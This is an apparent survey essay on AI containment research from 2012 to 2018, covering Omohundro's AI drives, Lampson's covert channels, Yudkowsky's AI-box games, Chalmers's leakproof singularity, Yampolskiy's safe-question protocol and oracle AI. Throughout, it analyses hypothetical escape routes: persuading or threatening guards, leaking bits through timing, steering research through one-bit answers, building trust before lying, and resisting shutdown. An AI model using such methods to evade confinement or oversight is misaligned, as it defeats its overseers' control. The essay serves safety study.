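# The academic literature on AI containment, 2012 to 2018

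## The idea of confining an AI before 2012

AI containment, also called "boxing" or "confinement", is the practice of restricting an artificial intelligence so that it can affect or inform the outside world only through channels its operators have authorised. A contained system might run on a computer with no network connection and communicate with one person through a text terminal. Between 2012 and 2018 a handful of researchers developed this idea in academic papers. The main ones were the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote first alone and later with James Babcock and János Kramár, and a group at Oxford made up of Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Most of the arguments they dealt with were older, and came from computer security, philosophy and internet mailing lists. Several of the people who made the idea known, though, thought containment would fail.

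These authors were writing about systems that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He also took seriously the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. If Good was right, confinement designed for an AI+ may soon have to hold an AI++.

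### Why a machine would test its limits

An AI with a harmless goal may not be safe without a box. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that even such an AI needs careful design, because sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves whatever their goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

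Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess will therefore try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because once off it can play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire more hardware and energy, which would help it play, and its goal includes no concern for anyone it harms in the process. It has a reason to rewrite its own software too, since a gain in efficiency carries over into every later game. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

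In the same talk, Omohundro discussed barriers to self-improvement, which bear directly on containment. If designers deny a system access to its own machine code, he said, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve whenever self-improvement serves its goal. If they instead give it an aversion to altering its code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of itself and modify only that. He thought trying to block every such route was hopeless, and wanted designers to work on how a self-improving system would behave.

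The argument's scope depends on its starting definition. The chess robot resists being shut down because it foresees the shutdown and chooses actions by their consequences. A system that did neither would have no such reason to resist. Omohundro used economics to argue that powerful systems will nonetheless end up like the robot. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will spend its time and energy driving in circles. A system that can inspect and revise itself has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies, and in the limit it behaves as a rational economic agent with a fixed measure of success. This argument concerns how self-modifying systems will develop, and it assumes that they have goals to begin with. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to dispute the point,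 which his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining to friends.

### The confinement problem in computer security

Computer scientists had posed a confinement problem decades earlier, without AI in mind. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, considered a customer program that gives data to a service program owned by someone else, for example to calculate a tax bill. System designers already knew how to stop the service from reading data it had no permission to read. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing on the data it did have permission to read. Such a leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer, because it usually leaves the customer no evidence.

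Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the channel they use. Storage channels are places where the service can write and some unconfined program can read. For example, the service can put the data in a temporary file, which the service's owner reads before the system deletes it. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has to produce anyway. The owner must get a copy of the bill, for example, so the service can encode data in it. Covert channels are paths that nobody intended to carry information. A service that varies its ratio of computing to input and output changes how the whole machine performs, and another program running at the same time can observe and decode the changes.

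Some storage channels are hard to recognise as storage. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. A service that can only read a file can therefore send a signal by opening or closing it, which the owner's program detects by trying to open the file for writing. Lampson gave a procedure that transmits a continuous stream of bits using three such files, one for the data and two as clocks.

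A bill that can take *N* different values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so one restricted to a thousand possible amounts can leak about ten bits. Lampson estimated that suitable restrictions could reduce this channel to a few bits or tens of bits, and that reducing it to zero would take much more drastic measures. The covert channel is noisy, but codes from information theory can transmit a message through it reliably, if slowly, as long as the service has any effect on the machine.

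A confined program that calls no other program cannot leak, but Lampson judged such total isolation quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His alternative, which he called masking, lets the customer determine everything the confined program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill in advance from published prices, and the operating system holds the program to the agreed pattern of activity, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic. Because this enforcement might be expensive, a customer willing to accept some leakage might instead only limit the capacity of the covert channels. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

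The analogy with AI is imperfect in two ways. First, Lampson's service has an outside accomplice, its owner, who knows the code and is already listening, whereas a boxed AI would have to find or create one. Second, Lampson did not count the answer returned to the customer as a leak, because a confined program may by definition send information to its caller. An AI's caller is a person who reads the answer and may act on it, so the AI could use the approved channel for social engineering, which means getting past a safeguard by persuading or tricking the people who operate it. Masking does not help here, because the caller would have to specify the answer in advance, and they are asking because they do not know it.

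### Talking the way out

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called confinement of superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could hold such machines under rules or physical confinement and examine their results safely. Vinge's case centred on speed of thought. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally bring about release. At that ratio, five years inside the house take less than three minutes outside. The prisoner is only a human-equivalent mind running fast, which Vinge regarded as the weak form of superintelligence.

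He separately objected that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous models. The same objection applies to physical boxes, since limiting what a machine can do also limits what its owner gains from it. The house story is a weaker argument. It shows that the prisoner has far more time to prepare, but it relies on the reader's intuition that the masters would take the prisoner's advice, and many people's intuition was that they could just say no.

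People often suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, that programmers could keep an AI in sealed hardware with one communication channel until they were convinced it was safe. He usually replied that humans are not secure and that a transhuman AI would talk its way out. When one person answered that no argument could persuade him to release it, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself. His opponent would be the gatekeeper, with the power to release the AI, and the two would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let the AI out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him. According to Yudkowsky's 2002 web page on the AI-box experiment, he played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

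The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, then announced a suggested protocol to a mailing list. The AI player may use any argument, honest or not, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words does not count. Gatekeepers must keep talking until the time is up, but they may resist however they like, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs in the story. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the game continues as though the cure were real. Neither side may ever reveal anything except the outcome.

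People then began offering much larger sums, such as $5,000 if Yudkowsky could persuade them. He later wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he checked that they could afford the loss, then played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped there, saying that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. In total, he won three of his five games.

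Others have repeated the game, with mixed results. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion took place, reports that Justin Corwin ran 26 trials with no time limit, on subjects he had approached himself, and got out in many but not all of them. In 2013 a forum member called Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic. A reader who had seen the log of the second game confirmed that it followed the rules. These were somewhat harder on the gatekeeper than Yudkowsky's, since they forbade multitasking and answering every message with a single letter. Even so, Tuxedage thought gatekeepers should win by default and described AI victories as the exception. When asked afterwards about the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic had reconsidered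 and no longer stood by it, which would be too late with a real system.

Later accounts report wins for both sides. The AI player won in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but lost in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*. In the last of these games, the gatekeeper found it uninteresting. Nearly all the logs remain private. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists one exception, a game between two users called MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

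Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right, though anecdotes can settle some questions. If someone says that no possible combination of words would make them open the box, a single release by that person refutes the claim. If a human can sometimes talk a gatekeeper into releasing them in an evening, a far more capable system could presumably do it more often, so the gatekeepers' wins against human players give little reassurance about a superintelligence.

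The five games are not enough to estimate how often gatekeepers would release an AI. Even if the players had been a random sample, which they were far from being, three releases in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky won both games in which a release cost the gatekeeper $10 or $20, but only one of the three with thousands of dollars at stake. People may give way more easily when little is at stake, but with so few games this is a guess. The implication for a real gatekeeper is also unclear, since he or she would have more to fear from a release and possibly more to gain.

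Secrecy is the bigger problem. Yudkowsky defended it by arguing that if a transcript were published, every reader could say that this particular argument would never have worked on them. But without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether the winning argument was one a boxed AI could use or one that works only between two people who know they are playing a game. For example, the gatekeeper might agree to announce a release because the publicity would make people take AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky has said that he offered no bribe and that there was "no super-clever special trick". When a list member, Michael Wiik, objected that the AI player could lie about everything, including his agreement to the protocol, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and is the one who must announce the release. This protects the gatekeeper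 against cheating, but it doesn't help third parties find out what happened or help anyone train better gatekeepers. Yampolskiy also criticised the experiment in 2012.

The protocol also tests a rather weak arrangement, in which one gatekeeper has sole authority and nobody to consult. Its results therefore count against containment that depends only on one person's resolve. A reader of one of the later reports remarked that his response to a real boxed AI would often be to sleep on it and ask some other smart people. Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper ask for a week to think, but the AI player then announces that the week has passed, and the gatekeeper gets no actual time to think. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who is physically able to free the AI but has no right to do so, and left them for others to try.

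### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

Chalmers gave the subject its first extended treatment by an academic philosopher. He presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, where Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, recorded his central claim: "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". In the version published in 2010, Chalmers wrote that even designers who have tried to make an AI benign will want to verify that it is before giving it free access to the world. Because an AI with a body could compete with people for space and energy, or hurt them directly, he proposed raising it in a simulated world where it could act freely without acting on anything outside. He called the ideal case, in which nothing gets out of that world, the leakproof singularity. Yampolskiy borrowed the phrase for the title of his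 2012 paper, to which Chalmers later replied.

Chalmers then argued that the ideal is unattainable. Laid out in steps, the first part of the argument runs:

1. In a leakproof virtual world, nothing that happens inside has any effect outside.
2. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them. At a minimum, they must be able to observe it.
3. Observation carries information out of the virtual world and affects the observers.
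4. A truly leakproof world is therefore impossible, or at least pointless.

This claim is close to true by definition. It implies that some information must leak, but not how much would have to leak for an AI to escape. Lampson had already suggested limiting how much information can pass through a channel that cannot be closed.

The second part, which is more important, concerns the people outside. They will presumably have some means of giving the AI more access, such as an internet connection or a robot body, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on granting that access. An AI+ that can talk to them can describe the diseases it would cure and the lives lost with each day of delay. An AI++ could work out from human psychology which messages lead to release. Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's games here. Cutting off conversation is not enough either, because an AI++ that has read human texts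 could model its observers and behave in whatever way would make them let it out.

This led Chalmers to the conclusion Wood had recorded, that the designers must keep information from getting in as well as out. They should not talk to the AI or give it any information about humans. (Today's language models don't meet this condition, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing.) But the designers can't keep the AI completely ignorant, because people designed the virtual world and a clever inhabitant can draw inferences from the design. An AI++ might find quirks its makers had overlooked, or plan an escape just in case makers exist. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wants to escape from a virtual world almost certainly will.

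The argument assumes throughout that the AI is an AI++, and Chalmers thought the prospects much better with early AI and AI+. If designers avoid communication and "red pills", his term (from the film *The Matrix*) for actions inside the simulation that open a way out, he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which they could observe such systems without giving them control over the world. The method would not be foolproof, but he thought it almost certainly safer than building AI with a body, and concluded that, to improve the chances of a good outcome, "we should certainly design AI in virtual worlds".

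The makers would use the initial period to decide what to do with the systems. If the systems turned out to have undesirable properties, the makers could leave them in isolation and slow the simulation down while working on others. Chalmers was hesitant about switching it off, which he thought would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious. If the systems looked helpful, the makers could remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the systems to bodies in the real world and giving them access to their own code. One drawback is that the hardware limits how fast a simulated mind can run, and simulating a whole physical world would take enormous computing power. A less demanding design would give the virtual world simple physics and run the minds as separate processes outside it. The inhabitants would then find no brains when they examined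 their bodies, and would have trouble improving themselves. Chalmers did not see that as entirely a drawback, because it would also hold back an intelligence explosion while people were still studying the early systems.

Some readers doubted that even the early stage would work as described. In the comments under Wood's report, the writer Gwern pointed out that a virtual world able to grow an AI would need constant data input and meddling from its operators, and that ordinary programs had often detected that they were running inside a simulated machine. Both points count against keeping information out, which Chalmers's initial period depends on. Another commenter, Martin Budden, objected that minds raised in a sealed world would come to see humans as their jailers. Other proposals from the same period relied on cryptography rather than on keeping the AI ignorant, including the encrypted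 box Paul Christiano described in December 2010.

Chalmers proposed confining AI to a virtual world in addition to getting its values right. He summed up his advice in seven maxims, which begin with a preference for AI based on human brains and, failing that, for AI with human-friendly values. The last three concern containment: create AI in virtual worlds, allow no red pills and minimise input.

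## Yampolskiy's confinement problem and the "safe question"

Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2012 along with his reply. By Chalmers's count, about twelve argued mainly over whether AI or a singularity would happen, and only three asked how people should deal with one. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to build an "AI Nanny", a somewhat superhuman system that would stop anyone from building others until people understood the risks. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to rely on contracts and other familiar legal arrangements. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote the third, which was about confinement.

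### The 2012 definition

Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated Chalmers's idea as a security engineering problem. He defined the AI confinement problem as that of holding an artificially intelligent entity in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside only if a "confinement authority" has authorised the exchange. This restriction applies to covert channels as well as legitimate ones. He used "escaped" to describe an AI that breaks the confinement protocol.

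Most of this is Lampson's problem with an AI in place of the tax program. But while Lampson's service has only the methods its owner gave it, Yampolskiy's confined program is itself the adversary. It can study its guards, try another method when one fails, and may find channels that no programmer has thought of. Yampolskiy grouped such systems with viruses, worms and other malware as "hazardous intelligent software". He also widened the problem to cover information flowing into the confinement as well as out of it, as Chalmers had urged.

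Taken literally, the definition classifies some cases oddly. An AI that signals one unauthorised bit to an outside listener has escaped, even though it still runs on the same machine and may have gained nothing. An AI has not escaped if it persuades the confinement authority to connect it to the internet, because the authority has authorised the exchange, or if it sends a harmful answer through the approved channel. Yampolskiy clearly wanted to prevent all of these, since he listed persuasion among the escape routes and wrote rules about what people may ask. But a proof that only authorised answers get out would not show that those answers are safe, and most of the problems with his proposal come from this gap.

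### Routes of escape

Yampolskiy's protocol guards mainly against social engineering, in which the AI offers its guards rewards, threatens them or wears them down. In a comment on lukeprog's LessWrong post *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012), gwern called Yampolskiy's paper a pretty good overview and picked out two of its examples. The first is a threat devised by Stuart Armstrong. The AI tells the guard that it is running a million exact copies of him, each having what seems to be the same conversation, and that it will torture every copy that refuses to open the box. A guard who believes this has to put the chance that he is the original at about one in a million. In the second example, the AI shows a religious guard all the contradictions in his scripture that he did not know about, until he doubts his beliefs and the purpose of his life.

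The threat to torture copies of the guard is less frightening than it seems, because the AI would need enough information about him to copy his mind, which it should not be able to get from inside a sealed box. It also gains nothing by torturing the copies once he has refused. The attack on the guard's religion is more realistic because it requires only knowledge of religion and people. Both attacks depend on the AI being able to write whatever it likes.

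An AI can also attack through system resources, for example by varying the power its processor draws, without talking to anyone. These are Lampson's covert channels, and engineers have some idea of how to narrow them. They have no idea how to limit the next class on Yampolskiy's list, attacks that exploit undiscovered physics. A security proof always concerns a model of the machine, and a superintelligence might find out where the model is wrong. Yampolskiy also gave "pseudoscientific" attacks such as telepathy a separate heading, which was unnecessary.

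The remaining routes begin outside the box. People might free the AI out of sympathy, for gain or by accident. Information can also leak in, and each piece helps the AI to model the people confining it. This last route is a problem for anyone who wants to use the system, since an AI that can advise on cancer must already know a lot about human bodies and laboratories. Chalmers's advice to minimise input suits a system that people only observe, but Yampolskiy wanted to ask the AI questions.

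### A narrow channel and a list of rules

Arrangements for talking to a confined AI range from free conversation to complete silence. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, a survey of safety proposals, Yampolskiy (2012) applied this range to Nick Bostrom's idea of an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. His examples ran from oracles that can answer anything to experts in a single subject that can reply only "yes", "no" or "unknown". Complete silence is safer still, but it makes the AI useless. In his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers remarked that a simulated world nobody observes should pose little danger to those who run it, and that the greatest risk of leakage comes from simulations that people watch.

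The protocol in *Leakproofing the Singularity* allows the AI very little communication. Unintelligent programs carry out all supervision, maintenance and interaction, and none of them can release the AI. The operators obfuscate the source code and encrypt important modules so that the AI can run them but cannot analyse itself. People may ask it only what Yampolskiy called "safe questions", which a human could answer without the AI, and it must choose its reply from a short list of options. The strictest form of the rule allows only two answers, which must be equally likely. A group of experts reviews each question beforehand.

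Yampolskiy believed that this protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it. Security engineers apply the same standard to locks and ciphers, which should hold even when the attacker knows the design. The claim is plausible for the reply itself, since software can restrict it to a 0 or a 1. It does not cover leaks through undiscovered physics or what people do with the answer.

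### Two cures for cancer

In Yampolskiy's example of a safe question, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer and asks the AI which one to try first. The scientist could develop and test either cure without help in about three years of hard work, and both seem equally likely to work.

Suppose exactly one of the two candidates works. A scientist who chooses at random will have a cure after three years half the time and after six years otherwise, an average of 4.5 years. A truthful answer from the AI cuts this to three years, and a hostile AI raises it to six by naming the wrong candidate.

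Yampolskiy gave three reasons for calling the question safe: the two answers are equally likely to be right, a human could find the answer unaided, and a one-bit reply leaves little room for a hidden message. He concluded from the second reason that the AI's help could only speed up progress and would not change the outcome. That holds for an honest AI, which saves the scientist 1.5 years on average, but a hostile one adds an average delay of the same length. The hostile answer is no worse than an unlucky guess, which would also lead to six years of work, but a guess is wrong only half the time and a hostile AI can always give the wrong answer.

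Whether to ask therefore depends on how much the scientist trusts the AI. If its answer is right with probability *h*, following it takes an average of 3*h* + 6(1 − *h*) = 6 − 3*h* years. This is faster than choosing at random only if *h* is above one half. Yampolskiy's protocol provides no way to establish that it is, and the AI's record on earlier questions is poor evidence if the AI has a reason to build trust before it lies.

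The same formula explains why he wanted even odds, which make the AI's answer most valuable and least able to overrule good human judgement. Suppose the scientist gives one candidate a 90 per cent chance. Testing that candidate first takes 3.3 years on average, so an honest AI can save only 0.3 years, while a hostile one can add 2.7. The scientist should follow the AI only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

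In the same LessWrong discussion, commenter Luke_A_Somers objected to this condition. He saw the point of asking only what people could compute for themselves, but he thought an exact balance of probabilities was essentially impossible on any question people would care about. He is probably right, but an approximate balance is enough. If the scientist leans 52 to 48 towards one candidate, the trust required rises only from 50 to 52 per cent.

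A more serious problem arises if both cures work. The scientist will stop at the first success, so the AI's one-bit answer determines which drug the world gets. If one drug causes heart disease twenty years later, and only the AI can foresee this, the question is unsafe. Either drug would arrive on schedule and pass its trials, so nobody would discover the harm for decades. Yampolskiy's claim that the outcome stays the same holds only if the two options differ just in timing and the experts know this in advance.

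### When the answers add up

Somers also objected that limiting each reply to one bit achieves little, because people can always ask several questions and combine the answers. He meant that users would lose nothing under the rule, but the AI also has a chance to shape any extra information they get this way.

Each yes/no reply doubles the number of possible messages, so *n* replies allow 2*ⁿ* messages, and twenty replies allow 1,048,576. Loosening the reply format even slightly increases this number quickly, as these calculations show. The last row assumes an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

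| Form of each reply | Possible replies | Most bits per reply | Possible sequences of twenty replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | about 1 million |
| Yes, no or unknown | 3 | 1.58 | about 3.5 billion |
| One of ten options | 10 | 3.32 | 10²⁰ |
| 100 characters of text | about 10¹⁴³ | 475 | about 10²⁸⁶³ |

Timing adds to these totals. If the AI can choose which of eight moments to send a yes or no, each reply carries four bits and twenty replies carry eighty. To prevent this, the software relaying the replies would have to release them on a fixed schedule. It would also have to treat a refusal to answer as an error, so that silence didn't become a third option.

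At five bits per letter, twenty bits spell one four-letter word, and a listener outside would need to know the code. An AI with no accomplice could make better use of the bits by steering research. If each answer settles which of two directions a laboratory takes, twenty answers select one of about a million possible research programmes. Suppose that only one of these would lead the laboratory to build something that frees the AI. The researchers would almost certainly never find it by chance, but an AI that could see far enough ahead could lead them to it. That is a large assumption, because the AI would have to predict how people and experiments respond over twenty rounds. Still, counting the bits in one reply does not measure this danger.

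Erasing the AI's memory between questions would make such a plan harder to carry out. In his survey, Yampolskiy mentions an existing proposal to require by law that an AI's memory be wiped after every job, though he does not connect it with safe questions. Wiping the memory would not fully solve the problem, because later questions often reveal how the AI answered earlier ones, and a system that reasons the same way each time can continue a plan it does not remember making.

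### Finding questions worth asking

This matters only if some questions meet Yampolskiy's conditions and are also worth the trouble of keeping a superintelligence in a box. The answer to the cancer question has only modest value. A laboratory with enough money could pay for a second team, test both candidates at once and have its cure in three years without the AI, so the AI's answer is worth at most the cost of that second team.

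Longer lists of candidates make the AI much more useful. Suppose there are 1,024 possible cures and one of them works. Ten yes/no answers that each halve the list can identify it. Testing in random order would take 512.5 trials on average, whereas ten honest answers reduce that to one, saving 511.5. If the AI picks a cure that doesn't work, the laboratory wastes one trial and then searches the other 1,023, for an average of 513 trials in total, only half a trial more than if it hadn't asked. With two candidates, as in Yampolskiy's example, the possible gain is also only half a trial, so in this respect his example is the least favourable case for his idea.

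But the longer list makes his other conditions harder to meet. Running 1,024 three-year trials one after another would take three thousand years, so it is a stretch to say a human could find the result unaided. The longer list also gives the AI more influence. If sixteen of the candidates would pass the trials, the AI can choose the one it prefers, and the laboratory will stop there. Testing removes most of the AI's freedom by forcing it to pick something that works, but does not protect against anything the test fails to measure.

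Safe questions therefore exist, and some could be very valuable. A LessWrong reader who quoted the protocol at length did not see how anyone could construct one for a non-trivial case. That doubt seems too strong for questions about where to look first, which come up often in research. It is more reasonable for questions about policy, strategy or the design of new technology, where people seldom know that the alternatives are equally harmless.

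### Recognising a safe one

Yampolskiy left this judgement to a group of experts. They can reasonably check whether humans could answer a question unaided and whether the two answers look roughly equally likely. They are much less able to check that either answer would be harmless, because the danger comes from differences between the answers that only the AI can see. They would also have to consider the questions as a series, because twenty questions could each pass individually while giving the AI about a million combinations of answers with which to direct the work.

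A LessWrong thread called *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* informally tested how well people could spot the danger. One participant proposed a question, then conceded that it could have caused a lot of trouble after someone pointed out the problem. The same participant also argued that no question to a powerful oracle is safe until someone has verified that the oracle understands grammar as its users do. Another suggestion was to ask the oracle what to ask it. A reply imagined the oracle repeating that question back and then answering it with "42".

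Yampolskiy's format handles the point about grammar fairly well. An oracle that misreads a yes/no question can only return the wrong one of two answers, which does no more damage than a lie. If it misreads a request for a plan, it may produce a workable plan that nobody wanted. Letting the oracle choose the question, as proposed, would break the format entirely, since the reply would be open-ended and the AI would set the agenda. The participants were amateurs working without any procedure, so their mistakes reveal little about how a careful panel would do, although the panel would face an AI cleverer than the people on a forum.

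### Keeping to the rules

The protocol works only for as long as people follow it. The LessWrong reader who doubted that safe questions existed also doubted that the rule would survive a determined superintelligence, which could make people want to relax the constraints little by little. The AI could do this just by giving correct answers. The chance of answering twenty evenly balanced questions correctly by luck is less than one in a million, so after such a run the operators would be sure that the AI knew its subject. They would feel more and more foolish asking it which of two drugs to test when it could probably describe a better one, and they could easily forget that the run was no evidence that the next answer would be honest.

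Competition has the same effect, as Vinge had argued in 1993. In the discussion that lukeprog started, another commenter, timtyler, thought it "pretty daft" to expect people to develop machine intelligence in virtual worlds for safety. He wrote that people want such machines to help them attain their goals, which isolated machines can't do. He expected test harnesses, but no extensive restraint. His objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone would limit a useful system to one bit per question for years, but it doesn't apply to confinement as a way of testing a system before release.

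Yampolskiy proposed replacing human guards with unintelligent programs that have no option to release the AI, because a program can't be bribed or made to doubt its religion. The same LessWrong reader replied that an unintelligent program can still be gamed, and software contains flaws that a clever attacker can exploit. A very simple program that passes on one bit may be small enough for people to check completely. Even so, whoever maintains that program can replace it with one that allows longer answers. The AI would then have to persuade whoever controls the protocol, who may be a manager or a government rather than a guard at a terminal.

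Yudkowsky had also tried to expose this weak point in his AI-box games, which Yampolskiy described rather differently in two papers from the same year. In his survey, Yampolskiy called Yudkowsky the researcher who had done most to discredit the AI box, and wrote that the games had demonstrated that even human-level intelligence is enough to escape. In the paper on confinement, he called the experiments "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". When timtyler pointed out this passage, gwern replied, "Well, weren't they? That was the whole point".

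Both parts of the criticism are accurate, but "unscientific" is the more serious charge, because five games with secret logs can't support the survey's statement about what human-level intelligence is enough for. Wanting a demonstration to succeed is not a fault in its designer. The games also have little bearing on Yampolskiy's protocol, in which the AI can send only a yes or a no, to a program that has no power to release it. They do suggest that nobody should gradually loosen the protocol's rules to allow conversation again.

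### Buying time

Yampolskiy thought long-term, secure confinement of a superintelligence was unlikely to be possible, but he hoped his protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. The abstract of *Leakproofing the Singularity* describes a more secure environment that "might delay" harm while letting humanity benefit from the superintelligence.

Yampolskiy was gloomier in his survey, where he reported a general consensus among researchers that confinement is impossible to maintain. He cited Vinge's house, Chalmers's argument and Yudkowsky's games. These are weak evidence of a consensus, particularly as Chalmers recommended virtual worlds for early systems in the same article as his argument. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) later called proposals to limit the harm from AIs by constraining their behaviour misguided, and urged researchers to build systems with human-friendly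 values that they provably keep as they improve themselves. By 2022 Yampolskiy doubted that even this would be enough, and argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled (Yampolskiy 2022).

A delay can still be useful, but how long this one would last is hard to say, because Yampolskiy gave no estimate and it depends mostly on the operators. The protocol also slows down its users, since an AI that answers one yes/no question at a time will contribute little to the permanent solution he hoped for unless researchers have already narrowed the problem to a choice between promising approaches. Asking the AI which approach to AI safety to pursue would let a possibly hostile system make the decision in which it has the greatest stake.

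### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers called the article excellent and its analysis thorough, and he had little to add. He found it especially interesting to see the problem's antecedents in Lampson's paper. He did not discuss the protocol or the safe questions. He was unsure about only one point, Yampolskiy's view that people should never release the AI, even if confinement goes well and they have reason to believe the AI is benign. Chalmers wrote that as technology progresses, someone will probably produce an unconfined AI+, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign.

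The argument assumes that being first matters. In his survey, Yampolskiy takes a reason for this from Yudkowsky, which is that the first superintelligence may be powerful enough to prevent any others from emerging. If it is not, releasing a benign system would give less protection against a later malign one, though it might still help. Permanent confinement has a worse problem, because it works only if every developer practises it for ever. It is also hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's view that no box will hold for long. If a benign AI is going to get out eventually, refusing to release it only means that its developers don't choose when that happens.

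Chalmers's suggestion requires people to be able to tell whether an AI is benign. His virtual world would let observers see a great deal of an AI's behaviour, but it would also give the AI a wide channel for influencing them. Yampolskiy's channel is about as narrow as a usable one can be, so it provides very little evidence about the AI's character. Twenty correct answers about drug candidates would hardly justify giving a system access to the internet, since an AI that wanted to be released would have every reason to answer correctly.

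Chalmers argued against Goertzel that an AI nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time anyone has built one, somebody else will probably have an ordinary system one level above it. Makers who stop to verify that their AI is benign face the same difficulty, because even if they are willing to let it out, it may not be the first one out.

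## The question-answering AI of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) of Oxford studied the kind of system that Yampolskiy wanted to restrict to yes-or-no answers. Their oracle may answer in ordinary language, at whatever length its operators allow, but it can't act on the world in any other way. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, Bostrom was the first to suggest the name. The article came out in June 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, a peer-reviewed journal. Much of it lists ways to control such a system and explains why each might fail.

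The paper's key question is whether an AI that would be unsafe if free could be safe as an oracle, which only answers questions. Restricting an AI that would be safe anyway only limits its uses. If an AI would be dangerous even as an oracle, nobody should switch it on. The approach is therefore worthwhile only if some AIs are dangerous when free but safe as oracles, and if people can tell that theirs is one of them.

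Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom make three assumptions about the oracle's design. It runs on hardware in a limited space, such as one computer, which its operators can turn off and reset. It draws its background knowledge from a memory that it can read but not alter. People ask it questions and receive its answers through a single channel. Armstrong and his colleagues also assume that nobody yet has a safe AI of about the same ability, since anyone who had one could ask it whether the oracle was telling the truth.

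Giving the oracle a read-only memory goes against Chalmers's advice to minimise input. An encyclopaedia would reveal to it that people exist, roughly how they think, and what computers are.

### What counts as an accurate answer

Armstrong and colleagues distinguished the problem of containing the oracle from the accuracy problem of getting good answers from it. Accuracy is hard to define as a goal for a machine, although it sounds like the easier of the two problems.

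Suppose someone asks an oracle for the most effective way to end traffic deaths. Banning all traffic would perfectly answer the literal question, but the person has dozens of unstated conditions about cost, freedom and convenience, and the oracle has to know them to give a good answer. It can't list everything relevant, because nobody could read the list, so it has to leave things out and simplify, and every simplification is false in some respect. It can also mislead people with only true statements, by choosing which ones to include. To prevent that, the designers would have to specify which omissions matter to people, which is already a good part of specifying human values, the task they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

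An answer might instead count as accurate if an informed reader accepts it. But then the oracle does best by giving the most persuasive answer, which isn't always the true one.

Predictions cause further trouble when the answer changes the outcome. Suppose a finance minister asks the oracle whether a bank will fail this month. If the oracle answers yes, the news spreads, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with 95 per cent probability. If it answers no, the bank survives with 90 per cent probability. An oracle that aims only at accuracy will answer yes, because that answer is more likely to be right, and will cause a bank to fail that would probably have survived.

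### Isolation, throttling and resets

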